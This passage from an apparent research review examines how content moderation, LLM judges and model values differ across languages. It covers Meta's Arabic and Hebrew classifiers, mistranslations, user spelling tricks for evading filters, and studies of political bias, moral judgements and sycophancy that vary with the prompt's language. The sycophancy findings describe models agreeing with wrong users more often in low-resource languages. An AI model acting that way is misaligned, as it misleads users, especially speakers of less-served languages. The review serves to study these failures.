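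Glider was stricter than the human rater. In five of six comparisons, its scores were closer to the human's when the policy was in English. Its explanations sometimes cited names that weren't in the answer, and one assumed the user was Syrian although the question didn't mention a nationality. Invented details like these were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi.

The test is small, and only one person supplied the human ratings. FlowJudge and Glider ran only once, so some of Glider's inconsistency may be random variation that would appear even if it ran twice with the same policy. The GPT-5-nano figures are more reliable because they are averages of three runs.

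A filter would have difficulty catching some of the most serious errors in any language without information about the user's situation. When an Iranian in Milan asked how long they had to appeal a rejected asylum claim, the models gave deadlines of around 15 or 30 days and weren't consistent between English and Farsi. FlowJudge still rated an answer fully compliant and factual, although it couldn't look up the law. A filter that uses general safety rules may also allow advice to contact one's own embassy, which could expose a political refugee to arrest or deportation.

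## What do moderation failures on social media show?

Social media platforms have used better filters for some languages than for others. In the best-documented case, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had an automatic filter for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more posts in Arabic and missed more harmful ones in Hebrew. In other cases, moderators reviewed posts in dialects they didn't know, and translation software mistranslated harmless phrases as threats.

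Most of this evidence comes from audits, interviews and leaked documents. It explains how the failures happened better than how often they happened.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and about a rise in antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended an independent check for bias in Arabic and Hebrew moderation. Meta hired BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, which in 2022 published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, and examined internal data and individual cases.

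BSR found both over-enforcement (removing posts or penalising accounts that broke no rule) and under-enforcement (failing to act on violations) in Arabic and Hebrew. Relative to the number of users, Arabic had more over-enforcement, while Hebrew appeared to have more under-enforcement.

Much of this came from the filters. Meta had a classifier that flagged likely hostile speech in Arabic before anyone reported it, but no working equivalent for Hebrew. The company had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contract moderators in the weeks before the crisis. Harmful Hebrew posts were therefore less likely to reach a reviewer.

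The Arabic classifier probably made more mistakes in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects. The dialect is less common, and some of the human reviewers whose decisions trained the classifier didn't know enough to judge it. Meta may also have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand their dialect. These problems can reinforce each other. If a reviewer misreads a Palestinian idiom and removes the post, that decision can become a training example that leads the classifier to flag other posts containing the idiom.

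A company can make opposite moderation errors in two languages. As an invented example, suppose people write 10,000 posts in Arabic and 10,000 in Hebrew, and 500 in each language break the rules. The Arabic classifier flags 80% of the posts that break the rules and 5% of those that don't. Hebrew moderation depends on user reports, which identify 20% of the posts that break the rules and 0.2% of those that don't.

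| | Arabic, with a classifier | Hebrew, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Harmful posts missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 475 | 19 |

More than half of the flagged Arabic posts are harmless, so the number of wrongful removals depends heavily on the reviewers. If reviewers who know the dialect clear 80% of the harmless posts, 95 wrongful removals remain, compared with 285 if reviewers who don't know it clear only 40%. This can happen without anyone intending it. BSR found no sign of intentional bias at Meta, but it did find unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

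Language doesn't explain the whole difference. Meta bans praise of organisations that the United States designates as terrorist, including Hamas, which governed Gaza. Palestinians were therefore more likely to break the rules when they discussed their own politics, and the penalties were steep. BSR also had no data on how many Arabic and Hebrew posts actually broke the rules, so it couldn't work out how many removals there should have been. Even if the Arabic and Hebrew classifiers had been equally accurate, they might still have removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones.

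Each wrongful removal could add a strike to the user's account. Strikes made the user's posts harder to find and stayed in place unless the user appealed. Caseloads rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta didn't have enough Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers to handle them.

One of the worst mistakes was made by a worker at an outside contractor, not by a classifier. The worker was copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although many people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. A speaker of almost any dialect of Arabic would have caught the error, but nobody at Meta had to approve the change.

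### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations, and Meta reported on its progress every year until December 2025. The table shows the changes most relevant to language.

| Problem in 2021 | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| No Hebrew hostile-speech classifier | Launched one by September 2022 |
| Contractors could block hashtags without approval | Required approval from internal experts by September 2022 |
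| Arabic classifier probably weaker in Palestinian Arabic | Studied a dialect-specific classifier, then announced software to identify dialects in 2023 |
| Arabic posts not reliably routed by dialect | Launched dialect routing in November 2024 |
| No count of hate speech by target group | Explored ways to measure it, then dropped the work by 2025 |

Meta took more than two years to launch dialect routing after BSR recommended it. Meta (2023) explained that it required "a fundamental change in our systems". The new system detects a post's dialect and gives priority to moderators who are likely to understand it. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors, but its final update contains no error rates from before or after the launch.

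Meta counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented. That total is generous, because Meta calls a recommendation complete once it has done what it committed to, which in some cases was only partial implementation.

### Lower thresholds in October 2023

The next crisis tested some of these changes. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta (2024) says it routed Arabic posts more precisely during the war and added moderators for Hebrew. But it also changed how its filters worked, as Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell of the *Wall Street Journal* reported in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023).

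Meta's software normally had to be 80% confident that a comment was hostile before suppressing it. Meta cut this threshold to 40% in several Middle Eastern countries, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. The lower threshold worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but hostile comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta cut the threshold there to 25%.

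If the scores are accurate probabilities, a comment that just reaches the threshold has a one-in-five chance of being harmless when the threshold is 80%, and a three-in-four chance when it is 25%. The share of harmless comments among all those suppressed would be lower, because many comments score well above the threshold, but it would still rise if the threshold were lowered from 80% to 25%.

Meta said this was because more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules. That could justify some reduction, since a classifier's scores may be too low where abuse is unusually common. But BSR had warned that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic, which makes a low score even harder to trust. None of this reporting includes the error rates needed to judge whether 25% was reasonable.

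The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) describes several hidden comments that mentioned no banned group. Some consisted only of emojis or hashtags. Meta said it hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. The examples don't show whether the lower threshold caused the comments to be hidden.

The problem with Hebrew was different. Meta had marked its work on a Hebrew classifier as complete in September 2023, but the following month it acknowledged internally that it hadn't been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data for the system to work properly.

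### What critics still dispute

Critics say both of the 2021 problems persist. In October 2024, 12 civil society organisations wrote to Meta that it still removed too much content about Palestine and let inflammatory Hebrew posts spread. In their letter, published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), they asked Meta to publish the Hebrew classifier's accuracy, precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) and recall. Meta launched dialect routing the following month, so that part of their complaint is out of date.

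7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that signed the letter, told The Intercept in 2023 that the Hebrew classifier seemed very ineffective and that the group had received hundreds of examples of incitement in Hebrew. Those examples show that harmful posts stayed up, but not what share of such posts the classifier missed.

Meta itself may not have had good figures. In August 2024, the *Guardian* reported that internal documents contained no measure of "policy precision" for Hebrew moderation, although Meta measured the accuracy of its Arabic moderation. Meta replied that it had several ways of checking accuracy in Hebrew, including review by Hebrew speakers, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta struggles with content moderation specifically in Hebrew*. Publishing precision and recall for both languages would settle much of the argument.

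### Four languages studied from outside

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua (a group of indigenous South American languages). The researchers interviewed 69 people, including moderators and company staff, held discussions with 39 language technology experts, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results.

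| Language | Users who said a platform had removed or restricted their content |
|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% |
| Quechua | 42.2% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% |
| Kiswahili | 22.4% |

These aren't error rates, because some of the removals were surely correct. The respondents may also not be typical, since local partner organisations distributed the survey. The interviews are more useful because moderators rarely get to describe how they make decisions.

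### Moderators who don't know the dialect

Platforms outsource much of their moderation to contractors, who often assume that anyone who speaks a language can moderate all its dialects. For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed six current and former moderators. These moderators received posts from across the Arab world, whatever dialect they spoke. Even neighbouring countries use some words differently. "Qar'a", for example, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Contractors tested new moderators on dialects, but interviewees across the four studies said the test was easy to pass.

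Kiswahili moderation had the same weakness. Contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans, who also reviewed posts from Tanzania. "Shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator could mistake a friendly Tanzanian message for an insult. One former moderator told Elswah that when a Tanzanian post was unclear, moderators could ask a quality analyst, who was also Kenyan. Moderators' scores fell when they guessed wrong.

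Moderators also had little time to think. Some had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. At 1,000 items, an eight-hour shift without breaks allows less than 30 seconds for each. Many quit because of low pay and the trauma of viewing violent material, and their replacements took a long time to learn the rules.

Better language skills wouldn't solve every moderation problem, because the same words may be allowed in one country and banned in another. TikTok allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, but removed such posts from Tanzania. Its moderators had to know where a post came from as well as what it meant, and several found the regional rules confusing.

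JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns posts to moderators from the country where they were written. It uses automation mainly to remove spam and insults, and to take down heavily reported posts until a person can check them. Digital rights activists praise the results, but the study did not measure the accuracy of the moderation. With about three million users, JamiiForums is also far smaller than Facebook or TikTok, which would need many more moderators to do the same.

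### Moderators who read translations

Some moderators see only a translation of what the user wrote. Elswah and colleagues found that moderators handling Tamil had to review posts that software had translated into English, and were not told the original language. A representative of another social media company said the company sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review.

When moderators review translated posts, the process is translate-then-classify with a person as the classifier. A person can notice that a sentence sounds odd, which should be an advantage over software. But moderators who don't know they are reading a translation may blame the writer for the odd wording, and those who do know can't check the original unless they speak the language.

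Moderation rules can also lose meaning when they are translated. Former Quechua moderators described applying a policy that someone had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of its examples of offensive speech meant little in Quechua, and harmful Quechua posts stayed up because their terms had no Spanish equivalent and so didn't match any rule. Some users noticed this and used Quechua to post things that a platform would probably remove in Spanish.

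### Romanised text, Sheng and old training data

Automated tools struggle with the way people actually write these languages. Many Arabic speakers use a romanised spelling called Arabizi, and Maghrebi users often mix Arabic with French. Tamil users write in Latin letters and mix in English. They also tend to write as they speak, while much of the training text comes from formal sources such as government documents. Language technology experts told CDT that training data contain too few examples of these habits.

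For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) asked 22 experts on automated moderation what goes wrong with it in the same four languages. The experts included university researchers, founders of small companies and current or former staff of Meta, TikTok and OpenAI.

Problems with a moderation filter can start when its training data is collected. Several researchers gathered posts with public tools that often labelled romanised or mixed-language text as English because it was in Latin letters. Selecting only the posts labelled Swahili or Tamil then excludes many of the informal ones, so the training data will contain few examples of the writing the filter most needs to handle. A live system that identifies languages in the same way would send romanised Tamil to an English filter.

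Translation tools also handle some language varieties poorly. Kenyan researchers said that Google Translate handled outdated Sheng, the Nairobi youth language, better than newer varieties such as Shembeteng. Tanzanian researchers found it biased towards Kenyan Sheng over standard Tanzanian Swahili. Quechua experts objected to companies using old Bible translations and colonial-era texts as training data. One industry employee said that their company had so little Maghrebi Arabic data that it relied on an old Arabic dictionary.

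Old training data are a particular problem for detecting hate speech, which changes quickly. During the violence around Kenya's 2007 election, people used "madoadoa" (spots) to incite hatred. By the 2022 election, they had adapted a phrase from a popular song that means "I am not told what to do". A filter trained on data from the earlier election would not have learned to flag this phrase, and training it to do so would also lead it to flag posts by people who just liked the song.

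Even a correctly identified word can lose its meaning during processing, because many systems reduce words to a root before classifying them. Shahid and colleagues give an example in which software reduces a Tamil word for "nipples", common in sexual harassment, to a root meaning "sprout", so the filter doesn't flag it.

These are experts' accounts of their own work, and Shahid and colleagues didn't test the tools. The complaints about translation are plausible, especially since other studies found errors in informal Swahili, but they may not apply to the newest models. The shortage of good data probably matters more. Companies hold most of the relevant posts, and several have cut back researchers' access to them.

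### Users who change how they write

People who expect a filter to remove their posts change how they write them. In the Maghreb, users told Elswah that they replaced letters with digits, used a watermelon emoji for Palestine, or left out the dots that distinguish many Arabic letters. Tamil users added asterisks or spaces to words. Many of them were trying to protect news or political opinions that they believed the rules allowed.

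Over-enforcement can therefore make harmful posts harder to find. When ordinary users alter their spelling, as well as people with something to hide, unusual spelling becomes a less useful warning sign. A filter that treats it as suspicious will then remove more harmless posts, which gives more people a reason to disguise their writing. An expert at a technology company told Elswah that platforms retrain their models to recognise the new spellings, so users have to keep inventing others.

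A translation layer would probably translate this text badly. Arabic readers can often use context to recognize a word written without its dots, but a translation model trained on standard spelling may choose the wrong word or produce nonsense. Neither CDT nor Shahid and colleagues measured how often that happens.

### Mistranslations with consequences

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post, the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported. The post was a photo of him beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the caption before the arrest. The police released him several hours later, after they realised the mistake.

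The photo probably made the fluent but false translation more convincing to the officers, since attackers had used bulldozers in Israel before. Only someone who read the original could easily have caught the error.

Six years later, Instagram's translation feature added an accusation that wasn't in the original text. Some users' profiles contained the word "Palestinian", an emoji and a harmless Arabic phrase, which the software translated as "Palestinian terrorists". Meta treated this internally as an urgent incident and traced it to a hallucination by a machine learning system, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted in The Verge's *Meta's moderators can't agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023).

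A check on the translated text could have caught the word "terrorists", but it might have attributed the word to the user. A system needs to compare the translation with the original to tell whether the user or the translator introduced the problem.

The opposite error occurred in Myanmar. In 2018, Reuters found a Burmese Facebook post that used a slur for Muslims and called for all of them to be killed. Facebook translated the post into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Anyone relying on the translation would have left the post up. Facebook switched off Burmese translation soon afterwards.

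Text encoding also made moderation in Myanmar harder. Computers store characters as numbers, and most of the world uses the Unicode standard to match numbers to characters. Many people in Myanmar used another system, Zawgyi, which gives some of the same numbers to different Burmese characters. A sentence typed in Zawgyi looks garbled on a Unicode device, and a classifier trained on one system misreads text in the other. Facebook introduced automatic conversion between the two in 2019. As with romanisation, the language stays the same while the characters change, but the change is harder to notice because each version can look normal on its own users' screens.

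Facebook also had very few Burmese-speaking reviewers for years, so neither problem fully explains its failure to stop hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. The company acknowledged this failure in internal reports, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). In the same documents, it blamed missed anti-Muslim hate speech in India on a lack of moderators and filters for Hindi and Bengali.

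### Language figures in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms publish some of the information that Meta's critics want. These platforms must report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, and how accurate their automated moderation is in each one.

The first reports showed large differences between languages. In 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German and one for Dutch. Moderator numbers alone are a poor measure of quality, because English-language posts come from all over the world and the number of posts varies by language. The accuracy figures may be more useful, but companies can calculate them in different ways. A common one is the share of automated removals that the company later reverses. That figure excludes harmful posts that stayed up, and it looks better if users don't know how to appeal.

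The law also covers only the EU's 24 official languages, so a platform doesn't have to publish figures for Arabic or Tamil, even for users who live in Europe.

### Public posts and private chats

Outsiders discovered many of these failures because the posts were public. Users could see that a comment had disappeared, compare translations and send examples to groups such as 7amleh. About two-thirds of the people in CDT's survey had reported a post. Other users can't see a chatbot conversation. Someone who asked for harmful help and received it has little reason to complain, and someone whose harmless question was refused may stop using the service. An operator could therefore have a filter as uneven as Meta's in 2021 and hear much less about it.

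The technical causes of these failures largely apply to chatbots too. Chatbot filters also learn from human labels, depend on thresholds and may rely on language identification, so they can reproduce a reviewer's misunderstanding of a dialect or misroute romanised Hindi. Filtering a chatbot's typed messages but not its voice transcripts closely resembles Meta's failure to use its Hebrew classifier. Translating a chatbot's replies carries the same risk as translating Instagram profiles.

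Evidence about hate speech applies less well to chatbots. Platforms mostly judge what people say about others, while a chatbot must also judge what people are asking it to do. A user may paste an abusive message into a chat to ask what it means or how to respond. Platforms already have trouble with a similar case. One person who had been harassed told Elswah and colleagues that a platform left the harassment up but removed the person's screenshots exposing it. A chatbot can at least use the user's question to recognise why they pasted the message, if the translator preserves the question and the filter checks it together with the message.

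Errors also have different consequences on social media and in chatbots. A harmful post can reach thousands of people, which gives platforms a reason to remove doubtful content during a crisis. A chatbot's reply usually reaches one person, but the product may repeat the same mistake for everyone who asks a similar question in that language. Blocking doubtful messages is riskier in a health service, where a wrongly blocked question may be about an emergency.

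Chatbot operators also have less opportunity for human review. A platform can hide a post and let a moderator decide later, but a chatbot user expects an answer within seconds. A user who doesn't get one can immediately try again in another language or spelling, and the attempt will be recorded only in the operator's logs. However, the model itself may refuse a request that the filter missed.

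## Does the language of a prompt change the values a model expresses?

Changing the language of a prompt can change the values a model expresses, but how much depends on the subject. The evidence is most consistent on politics, where models from several companies describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. On general moral and cultural questions, some studies find clear differences between languages and others find almost none. A translation layer probably removes part of the difference by giving the model an English prompt, but the evidence for this is indirect.

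### How researchers compare answers

Researchers ask a model the same question in several languages and compare the answers. They may ask the model to rate a statement, choose between two options or write freely. If it writes freely, people or another model judge the text.

Some studies also compare models' answers with surveys of people. Suppose 65% of Swahili speakers would save a child rather than an elderly person, while a model chooses the child 80% of the time in Swahili and 67% in English. The model's English answers are closer to Swahili speakers' views than its Swahili answers are. A difference between languages therefore doesn't show that a model has adapted to the people who speak them.

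### Politicians and governments

When a model is asked directly for its opinions, small changes in the wording or the order of the options can change its answer. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues instead asked 19 models in late 2024 to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without mentioning opinions. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was.

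Descriptions in Chinese tended to favour figures who supported China, and those in Russian were more critical of the West. Descriptions in English, French and Spanish were similar and favoured figures associated with human rights and equality.

However, some of the gap between the Chinese and French results must come from who made the models, because Buyl and colleagues tested each model only in the languages it officially supports. Chinese companies built four of the nine models tested in Chinese but only one of the 11 tested in French.

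In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, put each pair of answers into the same language, and removed the labels. Nine research assistants then picked the answer that was more favourable to the Chinese government, and 75.3% of the time they chose the one the model had originally given in Chinese. On questions that weren't about China, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance, so the model was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

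Another model, used as the judge, rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to the Chinese government in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The team later repeated the test on models current in 2026, and all of them were still more favourable in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues trace the difference to state-controlled media in the training data. In CulturaX, a public training dataset, about 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64%) shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. When they further trained Llama 2 on just 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect was weaker in most other languages.

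That experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not how much it changed the answers of commercial models, whose training data are secret. The team also compared answers about 37 countries in English and in each country's main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more. This fits the explanation that state media influenced the models, although other differences between the countries could contribute.

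Other research supports the result for Chinese. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models took a more pro-China position in Mandarin on disputes between the United States and China. It balanced its questions so that a model couldn't score as pro-China just by agreeing more often in Mandarin. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examined 21,708 answers from models that process images as well as text. It found framing that matched the Chinese state's position in 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of answers to English ones. Most of the effect came from how the models presented the subject, so a team that tracked only refusals would miss most of it.

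### Trolley problems and everyday dilemmas

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models, including GPT-4 and several sizes of Llama, on 460 scenarios translated into 107 languages. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail, someone must die, and the model chooses whom to save. The researchers measured six preferences for each model, such as how often it saved the young over the elderly or more people over fewer, and compared them with about 40 million human choices from an earlier online experiment.

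Very few of the models matched human preferences well overall. Their agreement with people varied between languages but was fairly similar in major and minor ones, so a shortage of training data had no clear effect here, unlike in many tests of refusal. However, the models are old, and they had to complete a sentence about whom the car "should save". Without that requirement, a chatbot might discuss the dilemma without choosing.

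Models can also judge more ordinary dilemmas differently depending on the language. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave 13 models 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese collection. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

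Most models were more lenient in Chinese. Nearly all were also more lenient than the Reddit verdicts that came with the stories, so the shift generally took them further from those verdicts. But Reddit users choose to use the forum and may not represent English speakers in general.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested more directly whether models adapt to the people who speak a language. It gave 13 open models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' judgements changed with the language, but they generally agreed most with human answers when the questions were in English, even when those answers came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of each language. The changes seem to reflect inconsistency more than local knowledge.

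### Cultural tendencies in Chinese and English

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) reported some of the best-known differences. They gave psychological tests designed for people to GPT-4 and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Each model answered each test 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, according to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026).

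When prompted in Chinese, the models put more weight on relationships and group harmony than they did in English, and were more likely to explain a person's behaviour by the situation rather than by personality. Their advice differed too. When the researchers asked for the best insurance slogan, the models recommended one about protecting the family more often in Chinese than in English, and in English they tended to prefer one about the customer's own peace of mind.

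Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute how far these results apply. They note that the original tasks had only 4 to 12 questions each. Running the same few questions 100 times shows that a difference is stable for those questions, but not that it would appear with others. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 questions for each of four main experiments and tested eight newer models. Language had no overall effect in any of the four, although individual models differed on some tasks.

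The newer study isn't an exact repeat, because the original questions weren't available. Sun and Wang also made the models explain their ratings, which may have changed the answers. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu, Song and Zhang had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so Sun and Wang's instruction could have hidden an effect of language.

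The original effect may therefore be real for the two models and the questions that Lu and colleagues used, but it doesn't seem to be a general property of language models. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) also found mixed results. Models asked to describe a landscape included more objects in Chinese (an average of 10.7, versus 8.9 in English), which fits the idea that people in East Asian cultures pay more attention to context. But how the models framed the space in the scene did not follow the expected pattern.

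### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* measured it in six open models and 38 languages, on subjects ranging from entertainment to illegal drugs. The researchers wrote two replies to each prompt, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They didn't ask the model to write anything. Instead, they calculated how likely it was to produce each reply:

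score = (sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens) ÷ (number of tokens)

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a long reply from scoring lower just because it is long. If the agreeing reply scored higher, the model counted as sycophantic on that prompt.

| Model | 19 languages with much data | 14 with less data | 5 with almost none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
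| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models were most sycophantic in the languages with the least data, and the gap was about as large for dangerous subjects as for harmless ones. Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages, did as well in the middle group (including Hindi and Tamil) as in the languages with the most data. Training in a language therefore seems to reduce sycophancy.

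However, a model that couldn't read the prompt might choose the agreeing reply about half the time. Most figures in the last column are close to 50%, so they may reflect confusion more than a tendency to agree. Confusion would also explain why the subject made so little difference. Some models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous subjects in the rarest languages, which is harder to explain by guessing, unless the agreeing replies happened to contain more familiar words.

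The method also can't show what a model would write. A model might rank the agreeing reply higher when given only two options, but write something incoherent when answering freely, as small models often did with harmful requests in Somali.

### Antisemitism in Persian and English

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran. ADL's *Lost in Translation*, published that July, reports 800 answers to eight questions in Persian and English, but eight questions asked ten times in each language on four platforms would give only 640. There were probably ten questions, since the appendix mentions a "Prompt 10".

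All four chatbots were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English. When asked whether recent US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope in English but mostly discussed national interests and strategy in Persian. The Persian word is a common insult, so it will often appear without comment in Persian training text. When asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok answered in English that no credible evidence supported this, but in one Persian answer it said only that Trump was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

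The answers also differed on facts. In English, Claude described the war and gave casualty figures, but in several Persian answers it treated the war as something that might happen. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian. The chatbots may have searched the web less often for Persian questions, but ADL didn't establish the cause.

ADL's report doesn't give the share of answers that failed in each language, so we can't tell how large the gap was. The analysts read the Persian answers in an English translation by Gemini, and a native speaker checked only a random sample of 20 and some important examples. Language models can soften wording when they translate, as Nishimwe and colleagues found with French insults, so the translation may have added some of the vagueness, though it is very unlikely to have removed all mention of a war. The questions were meant to resemble those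 of someone who had come across conspiracy theories, and most users would phrase theirs differently.

### When the question or the speakers change

When a model answers differently in two languages, the difference may come from the question. ADL's word "Jewlike" is rare and shocking in English, but its Persian equivalent is familiar, so even a correct translation changes the question. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate for all 107 languages and checked the translations in fewer than half of them. Li and colleagues tested their translations in several ways and got a similar result when they replaced their original translators with Google Translate, so translation errors probably don't explain their main finding, though some idioms have no exact equivalent.

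Language is also a poor guide to culture. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) points out that people in Singapore and Malaysia use English widely but tend to emphasize the group more than Americans do. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima may disagree roughly as much as speakers of two different languages. Waight and colleagues reduced this problem in their 37-country comparison by choosing languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country. This excluded Spanish and Arabic, the languages from which it would be hardest to infer what a product's users believe.

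Naming a country in a prompt may affect the values a model expresses more than changing the prompt's language does. *Whose Values Are Generated* (2026) tested six text-to-image systems and scored the pictures for values such as acceptance of hierarchy. Replacing references to the United States with ones to China raised the hierarchy score by 0.31 in English prompts and 0.28 in Chinese ones. Changing only the language moved no score by more than 0.09 on average. Most of the systems still kept the same general leanings whichever country the prompt named. Text models may behave differently from these image systems.

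### What a translation layer changes

A translation layer removes the language cue, so the model may answer a Persian speaker's question as it would answer an English speaker's. The names, places and customs in the question remain, so the model may still infer where the user lives.

None of these studies compared a product's answers to value questions with and without a translation layer. Li and colleagues came closest. They separately varied the language of a story and the language of the model's written reasoning, then measured how often the model blamed the person telling the story. These figures are invented to show how the method works.

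| Language of the story | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 38% |
| Chinese | 42% | 34% |

Changing the story's language moves the result by 3 points when the model reasons in English and by 4 when it reasons in Chinese, an average of 3.5. Changing the reasoning language moves it by 7 points for the English story and 8 for the Chinese one, an average of 7.5. In the actual experiment, which used nine models, the averages were 3.5 points for the story's language and 7.2 for the reasoning language.

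Translating first would normally change both. In the invented example, a Chinese user's story would move from the bottom right of the table to the top left, and the model would blame the user 45% of the time instead of 34%. The real shift would vary by model. Most models were more lenient in Chinese, so we can infer that a Chinese speaker using a product that translates would often get a somewhat harsher verdict. The user would read the verdict in Chinese and have no reason to suspect that English had affected it.

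The effect might be smaller for a model that already reasons in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini didn't reason in Chinese even when Li and colleagues told them to, so for these models a translation layer may change only the language of the story. Language alone may also account for less than the full 7.2 points, because the instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as a native Chinese speaker, which is a cultural cue.

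On political questions, a translation layer would probably make answers to Chinese users less favourable to the Chinese government. Waight and colleagues note that companies could remove the difference between languages by translating behind the scenes, but argue that this would hide a symptom without solving the problem, because state media would still be in the training data. Training Llama on scripted news also affected its English answers somewhat.

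ADL's English results suggest that, with a translation layer, a Persian speaker would probably have received an answer that mentioned the war and called the insult antisemitic. But if the translator replaced the Persian word for "Jewlike" with a general insult such as "treacherous", the model would have no antisemitism to identify.

Translation could also reduce sycophancy in languages that a model understands poorly. If Mistral agreed with users as often in English as it did on average in the languages with the most data, translating prompts into English first would cut its rate of agreement in the rarest languages from 57% to about 28%. This assumes the translator works well in those languages, where translation errors are most likely.

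Translating the reply back can change its character again. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared English and Japanese descriptions of images, which differed in how much they focused on the background. Translating descriptions back into their original language only partly restored the original style, by around 10% on average. A reply translated back into Persian or Japanese may therefore keep the emphasis of an English answer.

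There is even less evidence on mixed-language prompts, since none of these studies asked value questions in a mixture such as Hindi and English. Li and colleagues combined a story in one language with reasoning in another, which is only loosely similar. Their results suggest that the language a model reasons and replies in may matter more than the proportion of words in each language. If so, the models in *OLA* that answered English questions in Korean because of a few Korean nouns might also have expressed different values, but this is a guess because *OLA* didn't test values.

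### Should a model's values vary with language?

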